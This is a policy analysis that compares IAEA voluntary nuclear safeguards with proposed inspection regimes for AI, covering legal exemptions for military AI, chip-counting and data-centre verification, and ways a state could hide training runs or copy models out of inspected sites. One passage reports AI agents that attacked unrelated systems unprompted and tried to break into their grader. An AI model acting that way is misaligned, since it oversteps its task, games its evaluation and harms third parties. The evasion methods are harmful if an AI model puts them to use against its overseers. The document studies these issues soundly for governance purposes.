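The IAEA gives three considerations for choosing a facility in one of the five states. Selection may fulfil a legal obligation the state took on in another agreement, such as a promise to a supplier. It may give inspectors useful experience with a new method or instrument, or it may save money on inspections elsewhere.

The last of these works through exports. Suppose an enrichment plant in Britain sends cylinders of low-enriched uranium to a fuel factory in South Korea. If inspectors measure and seal the cylinders before they leave Britain, inspectors in South Korea only have to check that the seals are intact, instead of measuring the cylinders themselves. An inspection in a nuclear-weapon state can therefore reduce the work of verifying South Korea's promise.

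The five states' additional protocols help in a similar way, by giving the IAEA information that could strengthen its conclusions about other countries. For instance, if an American company reports that it sold specialised reactor equipment abroad, and the buyer's government never mentioned it, the IAEA can ask that government about the sale. Helping to check other countries may be the most useful thing inspection in a nuclear-armed state does for security, even though it has little to do with that state's own plutonium.

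Training and testing were larger benefits in the early years. Von Baeckmann's main example is the test at Capenhurst for highly enriched uranium in pipes, and he also mentions experience with reporting on very large stocks. Carlson and colleagues add that the nuclear-weapon states themselves benefited by learning at least a little about the burden their treaty placed on others. Von Baeckmann thought the inspections had also accustomed those governments to having international inspectors on their territory, which a later disarmament agreement would require.

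He acknowledged that inspecting the armed states "does not make a direct contribution to non-proliferation". It gives assurance about only a small part of their nuclear material, and they can withdraw even that part simply by giving notice. His main defence of the inspections was that they had persuaded other countries to accept safeguards.

### Did the offers bring countries into the treaty?

West Germany and Japan were the most important of the industrial countries that the American and British governments hoped to win over with their offers. West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969 and ratified it in May 1975. Japan signed in February 1970 and ratified in June 1976.

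Britain's agreement with the IAEA took effect in August 1978 and the American one in December 1980. No inspector had visited an American or British plant under these agreements when West Germany and Japan committed themselves, so inspections cannot have persuaded them to do so.

The promise may well have helped, because it answered the complaint that had held up the treaty. Presidents Nixon and Ford renewed Johnson's offer, so it still stood when West Germany and Japan ratified. It was also believable, because the United States had voluntarily put four reactors under IAEA inspection in 1962, years before the treaty existed. Von Baeckmann cites a paragraph of West Germany's declaration at signing as an example of the offers' influence. West Germany and Japan also cared which American and British plants the IAEA inspected, which suggests they thought the offers were worth something.

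But both countries then waited more than five years to ratify, even though the offer stood throughout, so other things must also have mattered. West Germany wanted Euratom to keep a large role in inspecting its plants, and the IAEA and Euratom had to negotiate an agreement about that. Japan announced when it signed that its own safeguards agreement must not put it at a disadvantage compared with other members, and it cared most about the comparison with the Euratom countries. Both also relied on the United States for protection, which gave them a reason to join whether or not American fuel factories were inspected. The offers removed one objection among several, and it is hard to say how much that objection mattered by 1975.

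There is much less evidence that the inspections themselves persuaded any country to accept safeguards. Von Baeckmann wrote that there was "no doubt" the offers had encouraged some countries to do so. But he also reported that the spread of safeguards to the remaining countries without nuclear weapons had stagnated over the previous ten years, the same period in which the IAEA began inspecting in Britain, the United States, France and the Soviet Union.

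The inspections could still have helped keep the treaty's members satisfied. If the United States had ignored its promise after Japan ratified, Japanese companies would have had a legitimate grievance, and other American promises would have looked less reliable. At a 1985 conference to review the treaty, its members expressed satisfaction that four of the five states had signed agreements. They also asked for a study of whether the IAEA could extend its inspections in those states. No country is known to have made its continued membership depend on the study's outcome.

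### The argument over fairness

Industrial countries were the first to complain about unequal treatment, but the complaint now comes mostly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mainly developing countries. Many of them have little nuclear industry. In a paper for a 2025 meeting of treaty members, the group called on the nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards. Some industrial countries ask only for wider use of the existing agreements.

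The strongest text all the members have agreed on is still Action 30 of the 2010 review conference, which calls for wider safeguards in the armed states. Its final clause puts off real equality by saying that comprehensive safeguards and additional protocols should apply to everyone only "once the complete elimination of nuclear weapons has been achieved". The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Members disagreed about the conflict in the Middle East and Iran's nuclear programme, among other things. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime".

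Hibbs gives the main reply to calls for more inspection, arguing that in most cases the benefit of safeguarding one more plant in an armed state is "minimal or even zero". If a country has five reprocessing plants and the IAEA inspects four, the government can still separate plutonium for weapons at the fifth, so inspecting four constrains it no more than inspecting three. He also doubts that more inspection would win much goodwill. Most countries without nuclear weapons care far more about whether the five nuclear-weapon states will disarm than about who inspects their power stations, and he does not expect wider inspection to win over the critical states that withhold support from other treaties, such as the nuclear test ban.

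He is right about security, as long as the nuclear-weapon states may lawfully make weapons material elsewhere. But the unequal treatment also gives countries that do not want stricter inspection a respectable case to make in public, a drawback his argument mostly leaves out. At a meeting in 2025, Brazil defended its refusal to sign an additional protocol by quoting the final clause of Action 30, and Iran said that any demand for commitments beyond a comprehensive agreement was "unacceptable". Both governments have their own reasons for resisting, and might do so even if the IAEA inspected every reactor in the United States. Most countries have accepted stricter inspection despite the unequal treatment, and 136 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force at the end of 2023.

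Inspection and equality are separate goals with very different costs, though the debate tends to treat them as the same thing. Sending inspectors to every civilian plant in the five states would cost more than the IAEA's whole safeguards budget. Giving up the right to withdraw civilian plutonium for weapons would cost almost nothing to administer, at least at plants the IAEA already inspects. India has accepted such a rule for its listed facilities, and Britain has followed a similar policy since 1998. A binding promise from all five would narrow the legal gap between them and countries like Japan or Brazil more than a few additional inspections would. None of the five has made such a promise for its whole civilian industry.

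### Inspection under a ban on weapons material

Much fuller inspection would make sense if the nuclear-weapon states stopped producing material for weapons. In 1993 President Clinton proposed a treaty, now usually called the fissile material cut-off treaty, to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for bombs. Governments have discussed it ever since but have not concluded it.

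Under such a ban, highly enriched uranium, which a nuclear-armed state may lawfully make today, could become evidence of a violation if inspectors found it in a centrifuge plant. In the example with five reprocessing plants, the fifth would matter most, and the IAEA would need access to it before it could say anything useful about the country. Hibbs therefore calls the value of safeguards under a ban "indisputable", though he sees little value in adding to them now. Von Baeckmann similarly wrote in 1988 that, with arms reductions in force, safeguards on all civilian material could show that none was going to the military and that material released from weapons stayed in peaceful use.

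Officials in Vienna told Hibbs in 2013 that verifying the ban might cost about three times the IAEA's safeguards budget, or more than $300 million a year. A cheaper version might concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing plants, since a country cannot produce highly enriched uranium or separate plutonium without them, but it would leave most power reactors with little or no inspection. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden plants, which they do not do in the five states today, and they might need access to former military sites.

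A ban on new production would also not cover existing stocks unless governments agreed to include them. The United States would keep the roughly 38 tonnes of plutonium it has not declared surplus, and could go on making tritium at Watts Bar, because tritium is not a fissile material. The ban would constrain China more, because its military stock is smaller and its arsenal is growing. If China joined, inspectors would have a reason to follow plutonium from the Xiapu reactors through reprocessing and into storage, and China could no longer take that plutonium for warheads by sending a notice.

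## AI laws and inspection proposals that leave out military systems

The nuclear-weapon states separate civilian from military work mostly by site. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have drawn a similar line for AI. The European Union's line depends on what a system is for, while California's and New York's depend mainly on who trains the model. None of these laws provides for foreign inspectors, but they show which systems lawmakers have been willing to regulate and who decides that a system is exempt.

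An agreement modelled on the voluntary offers would cover "commercial AI", the models and data centres that companies run for customers. It would leave out "state AI", which a government runs itself or has a company run only for it. Existing AI laws do not follow this division exactly.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, binds both companies and public bodies. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public or a private body. A targeting system that a company builds solely for an army is therefore exempt, while an AI system that a transport ministry uses to process driving licences is covered.

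Many AI products, such as software that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs, have both civilian and military uses. Recital 24 of the Act's preamble, in the text from the Council of the European Union, explains how the exclusion applies to them.

- If the company sells it to both road planners and an army, the company must comply with the Act. The army can still use the software for defence without following the Act's rules.
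- If the company makes it for road planners and an army later adopts it, the army's use is exempt, even if the army modifies the software.
- If the company makes it for an army and a police force later adopts it, the Act applies. The police force must make the software comply, unless it already does.

The nuclear agreements impose duties when material leaves civilian use. Britain, for example, must notify the IAEA when it withdraws material for defence. Under the AI Act, new duties arise when a military system enters civilian use, but Article 2 does not require an army to tell anyone when it adopts a civilian product.

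The exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI "systems" and does not mention general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Act has separate rules for companies that sell these models. A company that sells one in the EU would presumably still have to follow those rules even if an army built a weapons system on top of the model.

The recital gives legal and practical reasons for the exclusion. The Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. EU governments considered public international law a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. They also pointed to the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security work.

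Article 2 does not name anyone to decide whether a system is exempt. In practice the developer or user decides first, and a regulator or court may later disagree. This gives governments less control than the American safeguards agreement, which lets the United States alone decide which sites have national security significance. But a court would have to distinguish national security, which the Act exempts, from public security, such as ordinary policing, which it covers. This is difficult because some systems, such as one that searches camera footage for terrorist suspects, could fall under either. According to a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, this difficulty is likely to limit the effect of the exclusion, and a future ruling could bring the Act's scope into line with earlier case law.

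The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this exclusion unchanged. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed other paragraphs of Article 2, on product safety and personal data. The amended article, which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 2 Scope*, also still exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. An inspector with only the powers of this Act would therefore have little authority over a company's unreleased models, which may be its most capable ones.

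### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Unlike the nuclear offers, which deal largely with companies, the treaty deals mainly with governments. Under Article 3 (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must apply the treaty to AI used by its public authorities and by private bodies acting for them. For other companies, a party may apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act.

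The treaty therefore covers much civilian state AI, such as software that decides on welfare payments. Two clauses leave out military and security work. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely. The European Commission (2025) traces this exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

The rule for national security, in Article 3(2), is different. A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but it may choose to, for example by applying it to its intelligence services. If it does not, it must still act consistently with international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions.

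The treaty's "related to" is much looser than the EU's "exclusively for". Suppose a border agency uses one system both to sort visa applications and to look for spies. The EU's exclusion would not cover the whole system, because the system also has a civilian purpose. Under the treaty, a government could argue that the whole system relates to national security. Under Article 3, the government makes that judgement itself, at least at first.

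Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption". The treaty's official explanatory report applies the exemption to every type of entity, so it also covers a contractor working for an intelligence service. "Blanket" is a slight overstatement because human rights law still applies to the exempt work, but the treaty adds nothing to governments' existing duties under that law.

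The treaty was also not yet in force at its last recorded change, in June 2026. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Overheid.nl lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China or Russia. Only the EU, which is not a member of the Council of Europe, had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

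### California and New York

American state laws on the most powerful models depend on who trained the model and how much computing power they used. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to a "frontier developer". The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as "a person" who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

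Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Unlike the AI Act, these laws cover some models that a company never releases.

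Whether the California and New York laws apply to a government that trains its own model depends first on the word "person". SB 53 does not define it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists companies and other bodies, ending with "any other nongovernmental organization", which appears to leave out government agencies. The revenue test also seems to exclude them, since an army is funded by a budget rather than sales. New York's original bill had identified large developers by computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and that test could at least have been applied to an agency. In any case, the US Constitution generally prevents a state from regulating the federal government's operations, so California could not have covered the Pentagon by defining "person" more broadly.

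Both laws apply to companies that work for the federal government, with exceptions. The definition of "catastrophic risk" leaves out risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a company does not have to assess the risk that the armed forces will lawfully use its model to kill people.

A company that trains a very large model solely for the Pentagon is still a frontier developer under both laws, because neither definition depends on who the customer is. Giving the Pentagon the model counts as deployment, so the company must publish a report on it. The company may redact whatever it needs to for US national security, but it must describe the type of redaction and the reason, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

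SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal agency and a developer. If the Pentagon's contract forbade the company to reveal that the model existed, the company would not have to publish the report. The word "strictly" suggests that a contract that only made compliance awkward would not be enough. Even so, a federal agency can remove some of a company's duties under California law through the terms of a contract, without having to notify the state.

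Companies may still have to report accidents with military models. The definition of "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and this part of the definition does not depend on "catastrophic risk". If such a loss of control injured someone while the armed forces were using a company's model, the company would apparently have to tell California within 15 days, unless doing so conflicted with a federal contract, or New York within 72 hours. Both laws exempt these reports from public disclosure.

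The developer initially decides what to redact, and in both states the attorney general can sue over a report that does not comply. New York also exempts academic research at its colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium. These exemptions also favour publicly supported AI over commercial AI, though they are unrelated to defence.

### The same system under different laws

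The table applies the laws to four cases. In the last column, the army is American and the models are above the 10^26 threshold.

| Case | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A civilian ministry uses a company's system | Covered | Covered | The company has duties; the ministry has none |
| A company sells one system to the public and to an army | Covered, except for the army's use | Each government decides how to treat the company; defence is outside | The company has duties, but need not count risk from lawful federal activity |
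| A company builds a system only for an army | Exempt | Outside | The company has duties, but may redact its reports |
| An army trains and runs its own system | Exempt | Outside | Outside in practice |

The third case matters most for an inspection agreement because the laws treat it differently. A company that works only for the military is exempt from the EU's AI Act, but California and New York would still regulate it and let it withhold the details. An international agreement that covered "companies" would have to choose between these approaches. Otherwise, a government could exempt a commercial data centre by becoming its only customer.

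Lawmakers left the military out of all these laws partly because they lacked the power to regulate it. The EU has no authority over its members' national security, the Council of Europe does not deal with defence, and American states cannot govern the Pentagon. The exclusions are therefore weak evidence that anyone judged military AI to be less dangerous. National governments negotiating a new treaty would not face these limits and could agree to open military data centres to inspection, though they would still have secrets to protect.

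The AI laws also have no equivalent of the published American list of facilities eligible for nuclear inspection, which lets outsiders notice omissions such as the centrifuge plant in Ohio. Article 2 of the AI Act and Article 3 of the convention do not require governments to list or count the systems they treat as exempt, so outsiders cannot tell how much is exempt.

### A proposal that starts with companies

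Researchers have gone further than lawmakers and designed international inspections for AI, though their proposals have no legal force. Many of the basic ideas existed by 2024. The proposals differ in whether inspection starts with companies or with countries.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with companies. Each government would first regulate the firms on its own territory that train the largest models, in four steps:

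1. A company tells the government before it starts a very large training run, the months-long computation that produces a model. Later it might need a risk assessment or permission.
2. It reports how it protects the model from theft, and the standards become stricter over time.
3. Auditors receive anonymous reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. Regulators may eventually visit to check that nobody has tampered with the chips and that the reports are accurate.
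4. The company shares its safety tests, independent bodies run their own, and regulators might block a model's release.

One method for the third step resembles the information barrier that American and Russian scientists built for warhead plutonium. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with a training run the company has not declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about what it is computing.

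Random checks can work with a small sample. Suppose a company secretly uses 10 per cent of its chips for an undeclared run, and the auditor tests 30 chips:

chance of missing all the secret chips = 0.9^30 ≈ 4 per cent

The auditor would have about a 96 per cent chance of testing at least one of them. This calculation covers only chips the auditor knows about, so if a government could keep its military chips off the auditor's list, testing more of the listed chips would not help find them.

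An International AI Agency would then monitor and harmonise the national systems. It would begin by testing models, building on the existing network of government AI safety institutes, and would try data-centre inspections later. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield proposes giving each of these chips a unique identity and recording it in a register, with random audits to track the chips as they change owners. Access to chips would give countries a reason to accept inspection, much as access to foreign uranium did for India.

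Belfield concentrated on companies because the largest training runs need so much money, electricity and specialised hardware that regulators could focus on "5-10 of the biggest companies in the world". Several steps in making AI chips involve only one to three firms, whereas the nuclear goods that supplier countries control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He assumed that better AI would keep requiring much more computing power, and acknowledged that his proposals would be less compelling if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, changed this.

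The argument depends on who can afford to train the best models, and a rich government can afford it too. Belfield considers a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would carry out the largest training runs together. Inspectors who dealt only with private companies would then miss those runs. His security step also brings companies and governments closer together, because a company that wants to keep out foreign spies may need help from its own country's intelligence agencies.

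### A proposal that starts with countries

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers an agreement that limits the size of training runs and data centres, and describes ten ways to detect a country that secretly exceeds the limits. Its definition of a violation does not depend on who owns the data centre, so an army's data centre above the limit would break the agreement just as a company's would.

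These proposals cover countries because they are meant to prevent a race between countries. A government that feared a secret military project abroad would gain little from knowing that foreign companies were obeying the rules. Wasil and colleagues also mention a stricter arrangement, in which one international project would do the most advanced AI work and governments would ban it everywhere else.

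Three of the ten methods are inspections by national or international officials:

- At data centres, inspectors would assess the computing capacity and check that the hardware follows any agreed rules.
- At chip factories, they would establish how many chips the factory makes and whether the design is permitted.
- At AI developers, they would interview staff, read documents and the records of training runs, and perhaps review code.

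Two other methods use the chips themselves, which could report their location or send an alert if someone used them for a forbidden purpose. These methods need rules for chip makers, and some need more technical development.

A government could use the remaining five methods without the other country's permission. It could look for data centres in satellite pictures, including infrared ones that show waste heat. It could also check customs records, track large payments, encourage insiders to come forward, and measure electricity use. These methods could reveal something about military sites that inspectors are not allowed to enter.

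Electricity gives a rough upper limit on what a data centre can do. Suppose a closed military site draws 100 megawatts, or 10^8 joules a second, and its chips perform 3 × 10^11 calculations per joule (an invented but plausible figure). The time it would need for a training run of 10^26 calculations is:

10^26 ÷ (10^8 × 3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days

An outside government could conclude that the site was large enough to train such a model in under six weeks, but not whether it had been used for that or for running existing models. Wasil and colleagues caution that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

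A determined government could also hide a data centre. It could build it underground, release the heat into a lake or the sea, put it inside a power station, or make its own chips so that none passed through customs. Secrecy rules and a small staff would make it harder for insiders to expose the work. Each of these measures is easier for an army than for a company with customers and shareholders.

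Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest combining several methods so that each makes up for the weaknesses of others. But inspectors can enter a site only if the country they suspect lets them in, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that governments may see such visits as a threat to their sovereignty. Even an agreement without a military exemption would still depend on governments agreeing to open the sites they most want to keep secret.

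## Inspecting commercial AI while state AI stays closed

An AI agreement modelled on the voluntary offers would send foreign inspectors to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, but not to state AI projects. It could treat competing companies alike and give some assurance about the models they sell. It could not limit a country's total AI capability, because the government could do in its own uninspected projects whatever the agreement forbade at the inspected companies.

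### Equal burdens for companies

The nuclear offers were a response to a commercial complaint, and AI companies have reason to make the same one. Inspection takes up staff time, may delay products and may expose trade secrets, so no company wants it while its rivals are not inspected. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He also called on governments to require the same of other leading companies.

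Keeping military sites closed would do little harm to this aim. Japanese fuel manufacturers did not lose orders when the IAEA stayed out of American weapons plants, and an AI company in Paris would not lose customers if inspectors could not enter a Pentagon data centre.

The nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offers fell short of equal treatment mainly because the IAEA inspected so few plants. AI inspectors could do better if they had only a handful of large companies to watch, as Belfield expected. The number of companies would grow if smaller training runs also produced models worth inspecting.

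The exemption could be unfair to companies without defence contracts. Suppose one of two rivals wins such a contract and moves half its research into a data centre reserved for the army. Inspectors are not allowed in, but what the staff learn there also improves the models the company sells to the public. The agreement could reduce this advantage by covering every company that trains large models, whoever the customer is, as California's law does. Government ownership would be a poor test for exemption, since EDF and the Tennessee Valley Authority both belong to governments and sell electricity to the public.

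Companies would also want to protect their secrets, which can leave outsiders with little evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. International inspectors would probably face stricter limits on publishing, as the IAEA does. They could still treat companies equally if they saw the same kinds of evidence at each one.

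### Assurance about commercial models

Inspecting commercial sites while state sites stay closed makes more sense for AI safety than it did for nuclear security. Plutonium in a civilian store is dangerous mainly if someone takes it away, but a commercial AI model can do harm where it is, by helping a customer attack a computer network or by acting against its developer's instructions. Inspectors can look for these dangers at the company without knowing anything about the army's models.

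One incident in 2026 involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Amodei, a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. He thinks a more capable group with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry.

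Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would work inside each company, check that it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. This arrangement covers unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act mostly does not regulate.

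An international agreement could add inspectors whom the company did not choose and could not dismiss. The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

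Inspectors would also need a sensible rule for choosing which models to inspect. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the usual threshold of 10^26 training calculations would miss some capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

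Whatever the threshold, a finding about a commercial model would apply only to the version that inspectors had examined. The armed forces might receive a copy that refuses fewer requests, or train their copy further on secret data. Inspectors could report that a company's public models met the agreed standards but not that the country's AI was safe, and they would have to word their conclusions carefully to keep readers from assuming it was.

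### Limits on a country's total AI capability

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train AI models above a certain size, but exempted their armed forces. Each country's military could then train a larger model without breaking the agreement, even if every company stayed under the limit, so neither country would have much reason to trust the other.

The nuclear offers have the same weakness, since a nuclear-weapon state may lawfully make plutonium at a site it has not listed. But nuclear inspectors can at least tell when plutonium has left a site they watch, because the next inventory will show that some is missing.

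An AI model is a file of numbers, and copying it takes nothing away. A model with a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in about 27 minutes, or an employee could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive. The company would still have the original, so a material balance would come out perfectly:

closing inventory = opening inventory, however many copies have left

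Network records might show a large transfer, but the company keeps those records, and a government that wanted a secret copy could ask it to leave the transfer out. Returning the copy would not help either. A British defence site that sends back a borrowed container of depleted uranium no longer has the uranium, but an army could return a drive and keep a copy of the model.

The army would need chips to run its copy, but far fewer than the company needed to train it. A 2-terabyte model would just fit on 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each copy used 50 chips, to leave room for working memory, a closed site with 25,000 chips could run 500 copies at once.

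An army with a copy of a commercial model could also improve it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the two main stages of training. Pretraining produces a model that is good at predicting text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to do things such as write code and solve scientific problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives Anthropic's figures for three of its older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining results were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. An army with the staff and data for the second stage could therefore skip pretraining and still produce a better model than the one inspectors had seen.

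Counting chips is more promising than counting models because chips are physical objects that inspectors could track through a register like the one Belfield proposes. Counting them also avoids the measurement errors that occur at large plutonium plants. But a chip can switch from training a chatbot to training a targeting system without leaving its rack, and a company can serve the army over a network from an inspected data centre. Inspectors could count the chips correctly and still miss this military work because, like tritium at Watts Bar, it would be an output they did not measure.

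### What a small share of the chips could do

Even a good count would leave some chips unexplained, because companies resell them, scrap them and lose track of them, and smugglers move them. Suppose a country has 5 million advanced chips and inspectors cannot account for 0.5 per cent:

5,000,000 × 0.005 = 25,000 chips

Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can manage. The 25,000 chips together perform 10^19 a second. A training run of 10^26 calculations would take them:

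10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

The time falls in proportion as the unexplained share rises.

| Share unaccounted for | Chips | Time for 10^26 calculations | Time for 10^25 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 579 days | 58 days |
| 0.5% | 25,000 | 116 days | 12 days |
| 1% | 50,000 | 58 days | 6 days |
| 5% | 250,000 | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10% | 500,000 | 6 days | 14 hours |

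To rule out a secret 10^26 run lasting a year or less, inspectors would have to account for all but about 7,900 of the 5 million chips. For a 10^25 run, they could miss only about 790. Both calculations assume that the missing chips work together efficiently, which would be difficult if they were scattered across many small sites. With newer chips, the runs would take less time.

The 10^26 run also uses more computation than some leading models need. Anthropic said on 4 December 2026, according to Radar Digital, that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 calculations, including some that set new performance records. Some used considerably fewer, according to IT之家. Training a model with 3 × 10^25 calculations would take the 25,000 missing chips only 35 days.

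The statement worried people who favour agreements based on counting computing power. In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) applies it to Plan A, a proposal that would make advances in training methods public. Publishing them would be safe only if inspectors could monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit them, and backslashN suggests that smaller, unmonitored groups might soon be dangerous. One commenter argued that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long. Another pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26.

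Developing a model also takes more than a single training run. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that presumably went on serving customers, but developers also need chips for experiments that fail. A secret project starting from nothing would therefore need longer than 116 days, though one that started with a copied model and published methods might need less.

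The exemption for state AI matters more than any of these details. If the government openly keeps 10 per cent of the chips at closed sites, other countries must allow for 10.5 per cent of the total, not 0.5 per cent. The exemption also makes missing chips harder to investigate. Inspectors who asked to see 600 chips chosen at random from the full register would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 25,000 missing ones. But the government could answer that the missing chip was at a military site, where the inspectors would have no right to look.

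### Commercial models in military use

The armed forces already use commercial models, so the line between commercial and state AI would be hard to draw even for a government acting honestly. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Claude was part of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, which comes from the software company Palantir. After an American strike killed about 120 children at an Iranian school, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played, so it may have played none.

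If the head of Anthropic does not know how the military used Claude, inspectors at the company are unlikely to find out. They could test the model, read its training records and confirm that Anthropic had a defence contract. But the targets, the instructions and the model's answers would be in the military's records, which would be closed to inspectors.

Anthropic also sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to security. A federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one in September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain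 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel decision, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Foreign suppliers of uranium have had more success with such conditions. The United States does not fuel its tritium-producing reactors with uranium it has promised to use peacefully. But it made those promises to other governments and could lose future supplies by breaking them, whereas Anthropic was one domestic company negotiating with its own government.

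The dispute also suggests that the Pentagon would object to foreign inspectors. A government that sees a risk in an American developer's influence over a model would hardly want foreign officials inspecting that model. It could respond by running military copies only on separate, closed computers, or by training its own models.

### If a national project does the most advanced work

A government might go further and bring the training of the most capable models under its own control. Belfield proposes a joint project between the United States, its allies and companies. It would begin as a pilot, attract more investment and eventually absorb the remaining projects. He thinks it would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies or a single country.

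A government that feared foreign spies could reasonably want to move the best AI models into a guarded facility with security-cleared staff. Belfield cites a scale from the research organisation RAND with five levels of protection against theft. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop organised criminals and disloyal employees.

But an agreement that covered only commercial AI would then lose most of its value. Companies might still sell older or smaller models, and inspectors could still certify them. The inspectors' reports would be accurate but would leave out the country's most important work. In Russia, similarly, the IAEA monitors a store of reactor fuel at Angarsk but none of the enrichment plants.

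The agreement might even encourage governments to take over AI work from companies. If foreign inspectors may visit companies but not government sites, a government with something to hide has a reason to do so, and it would break no rule. In nuclear terms, this would be a withdrawal from safeguards, which the voluntary offers allow, rather than a diversion.

The history of safeguards also shows how inspections can create false confidence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that early comprehensive safeguards concentrated on the sites that states declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Inspectors could pursue a secret site in Iraq as a violation once they learned of it, but under an agreement that covers only commercial AI, a closed state project would be legal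 and nobody would have the job of looking for it.

Rival governments are unlikely to find this reassuring. Amodei wants AI developers to slow down, but he also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He leaves coordination with those governments until the last stage of his plan and warns that verifying their compliance will be difficult. If an American official shared his fear and suspected that China had a large military AI project, a report that Chinese companies' chatbots had passed their safety tests would not be a reason to slow down an American project.

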